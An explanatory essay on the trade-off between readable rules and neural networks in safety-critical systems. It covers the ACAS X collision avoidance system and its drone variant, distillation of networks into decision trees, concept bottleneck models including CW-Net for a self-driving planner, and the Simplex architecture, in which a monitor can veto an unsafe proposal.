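A rough calculation shows how much compliance could matter. Suppose that following a command leaves 3.60 percent of the original risk with TCAS and 1.48 percent with ACAS X, while ignoring it leaves all of the risk. If pilots follow 70 percent of commands, 32.5 percent of the risk remains with TCAS and 31.0 percent with ACAS X. If they follow 80 percent, 22.9 percent remains even with the old TCAS rules. This probably exaggerates the effect, because pilots may comply more often when the danger is real or avoid the other aircraft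 in some other way. But it suggests that removing confusing or needless commands could prevent more collisions than choosing slightly better manoeuvres.

Designers can also allow for pilots who respond late or ignore commands when they optimise the table. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer modelled a pilot who has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to follow the first command, which gives an average delay of about five seconds. If the command then changes, the pilot has a one-in-four chance of following the new one and otherwise ignores all commands. They tested tables optimised with and without this pilot model on half a million simulated encounters. The results below are near-collisions per million encounters.

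| System | Pilots respond reliably | Pilots respond unreliably |
|---|---|---|
| Table that assumes reliable pilots | 58 | 140 |
| Table that assumes unreliable pilots | 59 | 72 |
| TCAS II | 113 | 269 |

Planning for unreliable pilots made almost no difference when pilots responded reliably, and it nearly halved the number of near-collisions when they did not.

However, this model treats a failure to respond as random, so a simulated pilot is as likely to ignore an obviously sensible command as one that seems to lead towards the other aircraft. Real pilots are presumably more likely to ignore the second kind, so the model can't show how much an explanation, or more predictable behaviour, would improve compliance.

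### Compressing the drone version

ACAS X has variants for airliners (ACAS Xa), special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways (Xo), helicopters (Xr) and large drones (Xu). ACAS Xu can command turns as well as climbs and descents. Its table for turns covers 120 million states and contains, for each state, a score for each of five actions: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for certified aircraft computers.

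Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a neural network to reproduce these scores in 2.4 megabytes. The network is a compressed copy of the table and did not learn its own policy from flights. The main difficulty was that a tiny error in a score can change the decision when two actions are nearly equal. The researchers therefore gave a heavier penalty to errors that made the best action look worse or another action look better. The network chose a different action from the table in 2.02 percent of states, compared with more than 6 percent for decision trees of up to 100 megabytes.

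The first network was accurate but took 50 times as long as the table to produce a decision, so the researchers replaced it with 45 smaller networks. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final versions had slightly fewer near-collisions than the table (1.45 per 10,000 encounters instead of 1.47), perhaps because a network varies smoothly between the table's grid points. But their advice reversed direction in 3.1 percent of encounters instead of 2.7 percent, so the compression had slightly increased the behaviour that the engineers of the airliner version had worked hard to remove.

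A low average error can also hide mistakes in the states that matter most. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 small networks with the table. The networks agreed with it in 92 to 99 percent of the states that needed no turn, but in only 57 to 70 percent of those that needed one. Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 percent for turns, though for their single large network. Using parts of the original table where the networks are unreliable would fix the errors, but would take at least 65 megabytes for each of the system's five tables.

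Boniol and colleagues propose a binary decision diagram instead. It applies yes-or-no tests to the binary digits of the inputs and merges branches that lead to the same decisions. This reproduces every decision exactly and shrinks each table from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8. The diagram resembles a decision tree, which is usually readable, but the program that implements it has about 1.5 million lines of code.

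A computer can use the diagram to check a statement about the whole policy, even though nobody could read it. The researchers showed that ACAS Xu never commands a turn when a slower aircraft is within a certain range of distances behind the drone and flying in nearly the same direction. They also checked ten statements that earlier researchers had written for the neural networks. Four were false for at least one of the five tables, and each time the researchers used the diagram to find a specific encounter as a counterexample. Some of these statements had held for the networks tested earlier, so a proof about a network may not apply to the table it imitates. Such checks would help an auditor, but not anyone supervising a drone in flight.

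The diagram also stores only the chosen action, not the costs. It therefore can't handle several other aircraft at once, because ACAS Xu has to combine the costs for each of them. Without the costs, an engineer can't tell whether a decision was close.

### Approval and legislation in 2026

The FAA approved technical standards for ACAS Xa and Xo in 2020 and for Xu in March 2026, according to The Air Current, while the helicopter standard was still unfinished. Airliners do not yet use ACAS Xa. In AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance*, a manager at the manufacturer ACSS does not expect it to enter service until sometime between 2035 and 2040, because current rules require it only on entirely new aircraft types.

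A collision near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, increased the pressure to adopt ACAS X faster. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended fitting it to all aircraft that must now carry TCAS. On 7 December 2026, congressional leaders agreed on the final text of an aviation safety bill, the ROTOR Act. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) describes its main requirement as ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026) reports that, for ACAS X, the bill only requires the FAA to develop a plan for advancing the technology. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

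The Washington collision happened about 300 feet above the ground, and TCAS gives no climb or descend commands below 1,000 feet. The designers of ACAS Xa kept the same limit so that the new system would suit crews trained on TCAS. The NTSB has asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely give commands at lower altitudes. The Air Current notes that changing the limit could complicate training, since some crews would still be flying with TCAS.

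## How much performance is lost when readable rules replace a neural network?

Unlike the comparison between TCAS and ACAS X, some experiments isolate the effect of readability on performance. Researchers train readable and opaque models on the same data, or train a readable model to imitate a network and then have both perform the task. The measured loss ranges from nothing to nearly all of the network's performance. Much of the variation comes from the inputs and the kind of rule the designer allows.

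### A chart without data

DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme on explainable machine learning in 2017. In 2019, Gunning and Aha published a chart in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that became the usual picture of the trade-off between performance and explainability. It places neural networks at one end, with the highest performance and the lowest explainability, decision trees at the other, and other methods in between. Gunning and Aha call the chart "notional", so it illustrates a belief rather than measured results. They say only that the best-performing methods are "often" the least explainable. The programme aimed to escape this trade-off, with 11 teams working on models that would be easier to explain and still perform well.

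Rudin calls the general trade-off a myth for structured data (tables of meaningful variables such as age, price or headwind). She bases this partly on the Rashomon argument and partly on the repeated refinement of simple models. As Crook and colleagues summarise this process, a researcher whose simple model falls short should study the data, construct better variables and try again, and will almost always match the opaque model eventually.

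Crook and colleagues think the modest claim worth debating is that, for some real tasks, improving performance necessarily reduces explainability. One such task would prove it, however many successes Rudin could cite on tabular data. But a designer can't use the claim to predict whether readable rules would lose any performance on a particular task.

### Tables of named variables

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) points to a growing number of public-policy cases in which readable models were about as accurate as opaque ones, and measures the difference on two more. The models predicted which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail their final year and which of 21,613 houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. The paper did not test a neural network. Its opaque models all combined many decision trees, and the most accurate was XGBoost, which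 builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The most accurate readable model was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

| Model | Students: accuracy | Students: precision in top quarter | Houses: accuracy | Houses: precision in top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 89% | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 77% | 88% | 75% |
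| Single decision tree | 82% | 58% | 86% | 78% |
| Baseline that ignores the inputs | 77% | 20% | 75% | 20% |

The best readable model is one percentage point behind in accuracy in both cases. But the house model is meant to help tax assessors decide which properties to visit, and they can visit only a quarter of them, so the relevant measure is precision in the top quarter, the share of the model's highest-ranked houses that are expensive. Out of 1,000 houses they could visit 250, of which about 212 would be expensive if they followed XGBoost's ranking and 195 if they followed the decision tree's. That difference of about 17 houses can matter to assessors even though the difference in accuracy looks negligible.

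The table also shows that the loss depends heavily on which readable model the designer picks. For the students, logistic regression matched XGBoost's precision, while the decision tree's was 19 points lower. Anyone who had tried only the tree would have concluded that using a readable model meant losing a lot of precision.

Bell and colleagues then tested whether people could predict what the models would do. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 in property. Each person saw one opaque model, a random forest (an average of many trees), and one readable model, either a linear formula or a tree diagram. Some also got a chart of Shapley values for the forest. For each model, participants read the profile of one student or house and predicted how the model would classify it.

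On average, people predicted the opaque models' outputs about as well as those of the readable ones. In the education study, they did best with the random forest without Shapley values. They also rated the readable models as more confusing. When participants had to name the most important variable in a decision tree, they often chose the one at the top of the diagram, even when another variable mattered more.

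This result is weaker evidence against readable models than it seems. Each person predicted only one case per model, from a pool of four profiles, and everyone had already seen a ranking of which variables mattered most overall. A teacher can guess that any model will probably classify a student who has failed before as likely to fail, however the model works. Operators most need to predict a system's output when it differs from the common-sense answer, as with the drone with 50 percent charge in a 45-knot headwind. Four random profiles may not include any such case.

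An ordinary decision tree can be much less accurate than a neural network even when the data has only two columns. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Moayyedi and Yang (2026) generated 10,000 points, each with two numbers, and divided them into four classes with curved boundaries. A standard decision tree classified 57 percent of new points correctly, while a small neural network classified 98 percent correctly. Allowing the tree to test weighted sums of the two numbers, such as "battery minus headwind" in the drone's case, raised its accuracy only to 60 percent.

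A further experiment suggests that much of that gap came from how the trees were built. Moayyedi and Yang trained a "soft" tree, in which every input goes down both branches with some probability, so that the computer can improve the tests by small adjustments, as it does with a network. During training they sharpened the probabilities until each test was a plain yes or no. The finished tree was right 92 percent of the time. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this tree had up to 63 tests while the earlier trees had at most 15, and few operators could hold 63 tests in mind.

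The labels in this experiment also came from a single quantity calculated from the two numbers. A designer who knew the formula could have separated the classes perfectly with three thresholds. This is the kind of opportunity Rudin has in mind, although the formula involves the normal distribution and would be much harder to guess than "battery minus headwind".

### Choosing an airport in an emergency

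*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) examines nearly the same decision as the drone's, but in a cockpit. The researchers surveyed 46 participants recruited among Airbus A320 pilots, who ranked three alternate airports in each of 12 emergencies. The survey listed seven facts about each airport, including crosswind, remaining fuel and spare runway length. Twelve emergencies are too few to train a model, so the researchers generated 7,140 more and labelled each according to its similarity to the originals.

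They trained a neural network and two learning classifier systems, which evolve a population of if-then rules and keep the ones that predict well. In one system, each rule set a lower and an upper limit for every input. In the other, each rule applied when the situation fell inside an ellipsoid, a stretched and tilted oval in 21 dimensions, one for each fact about each airport.

The ellipsoid rules agreed with the labels in 86.3 percent of cases, the network in 82.2 percent and the rules with simple limits in 78.3 percent. Quintero Guzman and colleagues conclude that the ellipsoid rules offer the best balance of accuracy and transparency. But they describe the ellipsoid conditions as difficult to interpret, and a pilot could hardly check whether an aircraft was inside a 21-dimensional ellipsoid. The rules with simple limits, which a pilot could read, were about four percentage points less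 accurate than the network and eight points less accurate than the ellipsoid rules.

The ellipsoids may also have had an advantage, because the researchers labelled the new emergencies by their distance from the original ones, and an ellipsoid rule depends on the distance from a central point. The scores measure agreement with preferences extrapolated from 12 cases, and nobody knows how many of the choices would have led to a safe landing.

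Whether the four-point gap matters depends on how pilots use the advice. Suppose pilots override 1 percent of the correct suggestions from either system and correct a tenth of the network's errors. By the formula for the combined accuracy of a system and its operator, pilots using the readable rules would have to correct about 26 percent of the rules' errors to do as well as pilots using the network. That seems possible if the rules make errors easier to spot, but the study didn't test it.

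### Images, sound and text

Nobody has found a short set of rules about pixels, sound samples or letters that competes with neural networks at recognising objects, transcribing speech or writing text. Crook and colleagues point to the long failure of hand-built features and to large language models, which began to produce coherent text as researchers added parameters. They think the most plausible explanation is that predicting the next word depends on many subtle patterns that people can't state simply.

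A readable model can still be attached to such a network, but people may be able to read its rules without understanding what they mean. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) does this for networks that play the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man from screen images. Part of the network compresses the images into 16 numbers, and a decision tree then chooses among nine actions by testing those numbers. In one example, the tree chooses action 7 because feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608.

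Anyone can follow these three steps, but they don't mention a ghost, a wall or a pellet. The researchers asked participants to work out the agent's action from such policies. This tests whether people can do the arithmetic, not whether they know what the agent is reacting to. The tree has no terms for these objects, and some designers try to supply such terms by training networks to work through named concepts.

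### How a tree learns to imitate a network

The drone's decision to divert happens once, but many systems act again and again, and each action affects the next situation. Engineers often train networks for such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and learns to collect as much reward as possible. To get a readable policy, they can then distil the network into a decision tree:

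1. Run the network and record every situation it meets and the action it takes.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the action from the situation.
3. Let the tree act in place of the network and record the situations it reaches.
4. Ask the network what it would have done in each of those situations, and add its answers to the data.
5. Fit a new tree to all the data, and repeat from step 3 until the tree stops improving.

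Steps 3 and 4 are necessary because the tree will make mistakes that the network doesn't. Suppose the drone's network decides every minute whether to continue or divert, and the tree copying it continues once when it should divert. A minute later the drone is in a situation the network would never have got into, so the original recordings contain no example of what to do. The tree's next decision would be a guess, and could easily make things worse. Having the network label these situations gives the tree examples of how to recover.

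This loop dates from 2011 and is known as DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". In 2018 Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama built on it in VIPER, a method for extracting decision trees from networks that gives extra weight to situations where the choice of action matters most. The drone example shows why this helps. The rule "divert if battery is below 30 and headwind is above 5" differs from the ideal policy in two of the 16 situations, while the same rule with a battery threshold of 40 differs in three. Training that only counted disagreements would select the first rule. But one of that rule's two mistakes is a failed arrival, which brings its total penalty to 11, compared with 3 for the second rule's three needless diversions.

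A rule set's accuracy in copying a network can be a poor guide to its performance. In an experiment by Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, two kinds of rule set imitated a network that balances a double pendulum, one rod hinged on top of another. Both copied the network's actions with the same average error, but one earned 103 percent of the network's reward and the other 69 percent. The pendulum is so unstable that a small error at the wrong moment soon leads to a large one.

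### Rewards and tree sizes

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled ten networks into decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves, the endpoints that determine the action. On simple tasks, the trees lost little or no performance. The tree scored 488 to the network's 500 at balancing a pole on a cart, and both scored 355 at steering a swimming robot. The tree outscored the network 233 to 149 at landing a simulated spacecraft with a few fixed thruster settings, perhaps because it was too coarse to copy quirks the network had learned.

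On harder tasks, the trees scored far below the networks. A tree that controlled a simulated running robot scored 5,023, compared with 8,898 for the network, and one that controlled a walking robot scored 1,815, compared with 3,917. Ringer and Tokic suspect that 1,024 leaves were too few. A tree that size is already far too large for anyone to read, so a readable tree of this kind would presumably score even lower on these tasks.

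They then tried to shrink the trees. Their main method counts how often the policy uses each part of the tree, removes the least-used parts, runs the policy again and undoes any cut that lowers the reward too much. This last step is essential because a rarely used branch can still be vital. For example, a drone might meet a 45-knot headwind once a year, and a method based only on usage counts would delete the rule for handling it first.

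Pruning often removed much of a tree before the reward dropped sharply. The pole-balancing tree performed as well with six leaves as with eight. For a spacecraft with continuously adjustable thrusters, the full tree earned 90 percent of the network's reward, versions with around 120 leaves earned 52 to 62 percent, and a version with 32 leaves earned 78 percent. Some of the dip at around 120 leaves may be chance, because scores varied by 90 to 160 points from one landing to the next.

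Trees are particularly limited when the action is a quantity, such as how hard to push. Each leaf of a plain tree gives one fixed value, so the tree can only approximate a smoothly varying force with many small steps. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead use an "oblique" tree, which can test weighted sums of the inputs, and put a short formula for the action in each leaf. They then merge neighbouring leaves that behave alike and express the result as rules.

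For a car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, this produced two rules. If any of three conditions on position x and velocity v holds, the acceleration is 0.8x + 0.4. Otherwise, it is 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9. The table below compares such rules with plain trees trained through the same relabelling loop. It shows the share of the network's reward that each policy earned and, in brackets, the policy's size, counted as the conditions and numbers a reader would have to take in.

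| Task | Oblique rules | Plain tree |
|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | 98% (24) | 99% (185) |
| Swimming robot | 90% (62) | 95% (2,384) |
| Landing a spacecraft | 90% (316) | 39% (4,099) |
| Double pendulum | 103% (146) | 5% (4,147) |
| Hopping robot | 89% (720) | 17% (4,238) |
| Running robot | 78% (3,215) | 47% (6,032) |

Rules can balance the double pendulum, though a designer who had tried only plain trees would have concluded that they can't. The form of the rules caused nearly all of the loss in performance.

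The oblique rules are easier to write down but may not be easy for people to use. One condition for keeping a pendulum upright is −0.24y − 0.97v ≤ −0.60, where v is its angular velocity, and an operator would need time to work out what that means. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate the policies instead of people, and the models rated the oblique rules higher than the plain trees on most tasks. To judge readability, Ringer and Tokic only counted leaves. The running robot's rules, with a size of 3,215, are far larger than the ten-line rule sets that slowed people down in the experiments by Lage and colleagues.

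Rules can also offset some of the lost performance by exposing faults in the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took rules that described the network's behaviour in one region, mirrored them, and used them in place of the network in the opposite region. In a symmetrical task, this should not improve a well-trained controller, but on the double pendulum the best such change raised the network's reward by 5 percent.

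### One decision node for a bridge

One small policy for bridge maintenance comes from Moayyedi and Yang, who simulated steel bridges whose girders deteriorate through four conditions, from good to severe. Each year, the policy uses the share of girders in each condition to select one of five actions: do nothing, maintain, repair, rehabilitate or replace. The goal is to minimise the cost of the work plus the expected cost of failures over 200 years.

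A neural network with 4,745 adjustable numbers achieved an average cost of 1,541 units for each girder element. The researchers also trained a soft tree directly by reinforcement learning, without copying the network, and penalised it for using more inputs than it needed. When they sharpened the tests and removed the redundant ones, only one was left:

repair if 5.72s₁ − 0.663s₂ − 3.88 ≤ 0, otherwise maintain,

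where s₁ and s₂ are the shares in the best and second-best conditions. This rule had an average cost of 1,594, about 3.5 percent more than the network.

Since s₁ and s₂ can't add up to more than 1, the s₂ term only moves the threshold for s₁ between about 68 and 71 percent. An engineer could therefore remember the rule as "repair if less than about 70 percent of the girders are in the best condition, and otherwise maintain".

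This form also makes it easy to see what the rule leaves out. It never orders more than a repair, even when all of a bridge's girders are in the worst condition. Moayyedi and Yang added a requirement, of the kind a highway agency might impose, to rehabilitate the bridge whenever more than 10 percent of its girders are in the worst condition. In new simulations, this lowered the average cost from 1,591 to 1,561. A person who can read a policy can improve it by hand, which nobody could do with the network's 4,745 numbers.

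Two conventional methods that also give readable policies did worse, with average costs of 1,759 and 2,133. Both discard information by first reducing the state of the bridge to a single number or category. Using a poor readable policy therefore raised costs several times as much as requiring a readable policy did. These results depend on invented costs and a simplified model of how girders age, and a more realistic bridge might need more than one rule.

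### An exact copy can be unreadable

*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) describes a way to convert a neural network into a decision tree that makes exactly the same decisions, which avoids the performance loss that imitation can cause. The method applies to networks whose only nonlinear step is to replace negative numbers with zero. Each unit in such a network is either on, and passes its value along, or off, and passes zero. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum. The tree tests whether each unit is on, layer by layer, and each leaf contains the weighted sum for one combination of results.

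The drone's network has only two units, which calculate 2b + w and b + 2w. These values are never negative, so both units are always on. The tree therefore doesn't need to check them and shrinks to a single test of whether b − w is below 10.

But each further unit can double the number of on-off patterns, so 20 units have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible patterns. Most of these can't occur if the network has only two inputs, because 20 straight lines divide a plane into at most 211 regions, though all of them can occur with 20 inputs. Each question on the way to a leaf also tests a weighted sum of all the inputs, such as "is 0.31 times the battery level minus 0.08 times the temperature plus 18 other terms above zero?" The tree is exact but unreadable, as was the binary decision diagram for ACAS Xu.

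Nguyen and colleagues' second method learns a much smaller tree from the network's last hidden layer, but the tree is less faithful to the network. Designers therefore have to choose between an exact tree and a small one, unless the network has learned something simple.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that making an explanation more complicated makes it harder to understand but no less of an explanation. On this view, the million-leaf tree explains the network completely, but the operator still lacks an interpretation, which Erasmus et al. define as a more understandable explanation derived from the original one.

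### Should high-stakes systems be readable?

Rudin concludes that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The measurements on tabular data and the bridge support this where a good readable model exists. A policy that people can check and correct may well be worth a loss of one percentage point of accuracy or 3.5 percent of cost, especially since the designer's objective may be incomplete.

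The best reply is that preferring readable models sacrifices little performance only in such cases. A hospital that refused to use neural networks on scans because no short rule set could read them would miss tumours it could have found. Crook and colleagues add that an incomplete explanation of an opaque model can be enough, for instance if it reveals that the model relies on an irrelevant part of the picture, and that a complete explanation might make the fault harder to find by adding detail. Rudin's position is easier to defend as an instruction to try readable models first, with good variables and several forms of rule, and to measure the loss in performance before accepting an opaque model. The double pendulum and the student data show how easily a half-hearted attempt at a readable model exaggerates that loss.

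The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that validated accuracy can justify using an opaque medical tool. Erasmus and colleagues cite London among those who point out that human decision makers raise similar problems. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease without being able to say exactly how, and patients accept the diagnosis because the doctor is usually right. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. On this argument, if trials show that a tool makes better diagnoses than the alternatives, it would be wrong to withhold it from patients just because nobody can follow its calculations.

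The strongest objection to London's argument is that a trial measures average accuracy only for patients like those in the trial, at hospitals with similar scanners and data-recording habits. Rudin warns that opaque models often rely on accidental correlations in their training data, and a model that does so can pass every test at one hospital and fail at another. A doctor who could see the model's reasons might notice the problem. London's argument therefore depends on continuing validation after the tool is in use, and it is weaker for rare emergencies, where there may never be enough cases to validate the tool.

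It also works better for diagnosis than for decisions about who gets a scarce treatment. A patient with a suspected tumour mainly wants the right answer. Someone who has lost a place on a transplant list to another patient can reasonably ask why, and the system's average accuracy doesn't explain that.

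## Can a system keep a neural network and still explain its decisions?

If no readable policy performs well enough, a designer can keep the neural network and make part of the system readable. One way is to route the network's calculation through named concepts before it reaches a decision. Another is to have a short set of written rules block any unsafe action the network proposes. Unlike post-hoc explanations, both designs change how the system decides, so they can affect its performance.

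### Named concepts inside the network

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people have named, then makes its decision from those predictions alone. A network that identifies birds might first predict "yellow belly" and "black crown", and a small final layer would then choose the species. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the design to a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues. Supporters of the design expect people to be able to read the concepts, correct one and see how the decision changes.

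Suppose the drone's network has two concepts, "low battery" (below 40 percent charge) and "headwind" (above 5 knots). If the final layer receives only a yes or no for each, its best policy is to divert when both are true, which has a total cost of 3 over the 16 situations. If it instead receives a graded number for each, those numbers can carry the exact charge and wind speed, and the final layer can reduce the cost to 0. However, the labels then explain less. The drone diverts at 25 percent and 20 knots and continues at 35 percent and 10 knots, but the operator sees "low battery, headwind" both times.

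Researchers call this leakage. Training requires each unit to predict its concept, but Almudévar and colleagues point out that nothing prevents the unit from carrying other information too. This makes corrections unreliable, because changing the number for "low battery" also changes whatever else it carries. They propose penalizing any difference, during training, between a unit's value and a value fixed by its label, such as 3 for yes and −3 for no. A unit that outputs only 3 or −3 can't carry anything else. In the drone's case, this penalty would bring the cost back up to 3 unless the designers found better concepts.

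### How CW-Net explains a driving planner

CW-Net, short for Concept-Wrapper Network, adds a concept layer to a network that has already been trained. Eoin Kenny and colleagues at MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, published it in *Nature* in September 2026. The original planner converts data about the scene into internal numbers, and its last layer, the reward layer, uses them to score the paths the car could take. The researchers changed only this last stage:

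1. They removed the reward layer and froze the rest of the network.
2. In its place, they put a classifier that turns the internal numbers into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist".
3. They added a new reward layer that scores the paths using those concepts, and trained it to make the same choices as the original planner.

The car then drives with the new layers in place while a display shows the concepts. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained the classifier on 130 million labelled driving scenes. Matching the old planner's choices is a form of distillation, except that most of the old network stays in use.

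In an earlier version of the study, these changes altered the planner's driving scores by less than 1 percent. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) gives a similar figure for a comparison with leading driving algorithms. However, the planner was an older experimental one, and Tomov, who works at Motional, writes that it had "notable gaps". A more capable planner could lose more performance if it depends on distinctions that the list of concepts can't express.

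### Parked vehicles, a cone and a cyclist

The researchers tested CW-Net on a private track with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. The tests involved parked vehicles, a traffic cone and a cyclist. MIT News reports that the explanations helped the driver predict what the car would do in surprising situations.

In the cone test, the car repeatedly stopped near the cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the display showed a stopped vehicle ahead, although there wasn't one. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped, which a driver could have predicted from the display but not by blaming the cone.

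Removing the cone showed that the car would stop without it, but not that the "stopped vehicle" concept caused the stop. To test that, an engineer could set the concept to zero, run the planner on the same scene and see whether it still planned a stop. The label might also be the closest available name for something else, because CW-Net can only use concepts that its designers have listed. If the planner was reacting to an unlisted feature of that stretch of track, the display could not have named it.

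The car also stopped consistently for the cyclist, so the driver inferred that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But CW-Net's "close to cyclist" concept stayed low, and the driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and that emergency braking had stopped the car.

MIT News attributes this to a model that was not properly configured to detect the cyclist. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* is more precise, reporting that the perception system did detect the cyclist but the experimental planner was not set up to use that information. The fault was therefore obvious once somebody looked for it. A planner that used cyclist data but sometimes gave it too little weight would be harder to catch, because the cyclist concept could score high even when the planned path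 was dangerous.

### What people learned from the explanations

The earlier version of the study included an online experiment with 120 people. Their average agreement with a mistaken belief about the car was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The explanations corrected a particular misunderstanding, but correcting a belief at a computer is easier than taking control of a moving car.

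The *Nature* version reports different studies. According to The Rundown, one tested nine Motional experts and 30 non-experts, and another analysed 99 people after excluding those who failed attention checks. The larger study compared CW-Net's concepts with information about speed and steering. This is a more demanding comparison than showing people no explanation, since a driver can often guess that a car is about to stop because it is slowing down. People predicted the vehicle's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events.

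The larger study used recordings made on public roads in Las Vegas while a person was driving the car, so its results don't show how well the concepts would help someone supervise the planner in real traffic. The Rundown also notes that nobody has established whether CW-Net reduces crashes.

### How faithful are the labels?

Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the planner's final stage acts only on the concepts. This gives them a stronger basis than post-hoc explanations, since the concepts are part of the calculation. Tomov also writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but in the cyclist test the car braked because of the emergency system, which acted outside the planner. CW-Net's explanations can therefore be faithful to the planner's choice of path, but not to everything the car does.

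A list of active concepts also doesn't show which of them determined the decision. Suppose a planner scores stopping against driving on, and "close to cyclist" subtracts 2 points from both scores while "approaching stopped vehicle" subtracts 5 only from the score for driving on. The cyclist concept doesn't affect the decision, even if it is the most active one on the display. The designer would have to show how much each concept changed the difference between the two scores.

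The names of the concepts also need testing, because good driving scores are poor evidence that the names are right. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied concept layers added to frozen image classifiers, much as CW-Net adds one to a frozen planner. They found that layers of meaningless random "concepts" were nearly as accurate as layers of the same size with real names. Each random concept is a random combination of the network's internal numbers, and with enough of them the final layer can recover the original numbers and work as before.

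In a further experiment, models sorted pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, into 36 classes. One model classified almost every picture correctly. When the researchers replaced its final layer with the correct rule for combining colour, texture and shape, its accuracy fell to 4 percent, barely better than guessing. The model's concepts were mostly useless, but its original final layer had learned to compensate for them.

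The errors came from consistent mistakes by a second AI model that had supplied the concept labels. Random mistakes did much less damage. With a quarter of the labels wrong at random, a model still identified concepts correctly 98 percent of the time, because the mistakes largely cancelled out during training. CW-Net may therefore work despite some careless labelling in its huge set of driving scenes, but not if the labelling method always confuses the same two things.

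*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that could help show whether a model depends on what its concepts mean. Researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training pictures, so the labels contain no information about the pictures, and retrain the model. If the model depends on the concepts' meaning, its accuracy should fall to chance (10 percent for ten classes). One earlier model failed badly because its final layer could use extra information in graded concept values. CW-Net also produces graded values and displays them as probabilities. If its reward layer uses those values directly, CW-Net could have the same weakness, and a similar test on the planner would be more useful than another comparison of driving scores.

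### What a label with 23 percent precision tells a driver

A label can accurately report what influenced the planner and still be wrong about the road, as "approaching stopped vehicle" was in the cone test. In the earlier version of the study, 23 percent of the concept labels CW-Net showed were true (precision), and it showed a label in 77 percent of the cases where that label was true (recall).

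Suppose these figures apply to "close to cyclist", and a cyclist really is close in 100 of 10,000 moments. The label would appear in 77 of those moments and in about 258 moments when no cyclist is close. When it appears, the chance that a cyclist is close rises from 1 percent to 23 percent. When it doesn't, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent. The label is therefore a reasonable prompt for the operator to look at the road, but it is not reliable enough to replace looking.

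Precision also depends on how common the concept is. If a cyclist were close half the time, as might happen in a track test, the same classifier would be right about 97 percent of the times it showed the label. Drivers who learned to trust the display on the track would trust it far too much on ordinary roads.

False labels can still help someone supervising the car. A driver who sees an empty road and the label "approaching stopped vehicle" has good reason to expect an unnecessary stop. For this purpose, a label's match with the planner matters more than its match with the road. A missing label is harder to interpret. At 77 percent recall, "close to cyclist" would be missing in nearly a quarter of the moments when a cyclist was close, so one absence would not show that the planner had ignored the cyclist. The repeated stops in the track test gave the driver better evidence.

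The researchers describe CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested on one type of planner in a limited number of scenarios, and say that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities. The tests show that a real car can run such a layer and that its labels can expose unsuspected faults. But this planner had large gaps, and the track tests can't show how often the labels would be this useful with a planner that makes rarer and subtler mistakes.

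### Letting the network propose and rules veto

Engineers can also leave the network opaque and limit what it can do. A common design is the Simplex architecture, originally devised to try out new controllers safely. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a system with a high-performance controller whose behavior nobody can guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one runs the system.

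For the drone, at 38 percent charge and a 30-knot headwind, this could work as follows:

1. The network proposes continuing to the destination.
2. The monitor calculates the charge needed, which is 40 percent.
3. Because the drone has only 38 percent, the monitor blocks the proposal.
4. The safe controller flies the drone to the nearer landing site.
5. The operator sees "Continue blocked: 38 percent available, 40 needed at 30 knots".

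If the drone had 45 percent, the monitor would let the network's proposal through. The safe controller, unlike the network, doesn't need to be able to complete deliveries. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises this difference. The safe controller only has to be simple enough for engineers to verify that it can keep the system safe or return it to safety.

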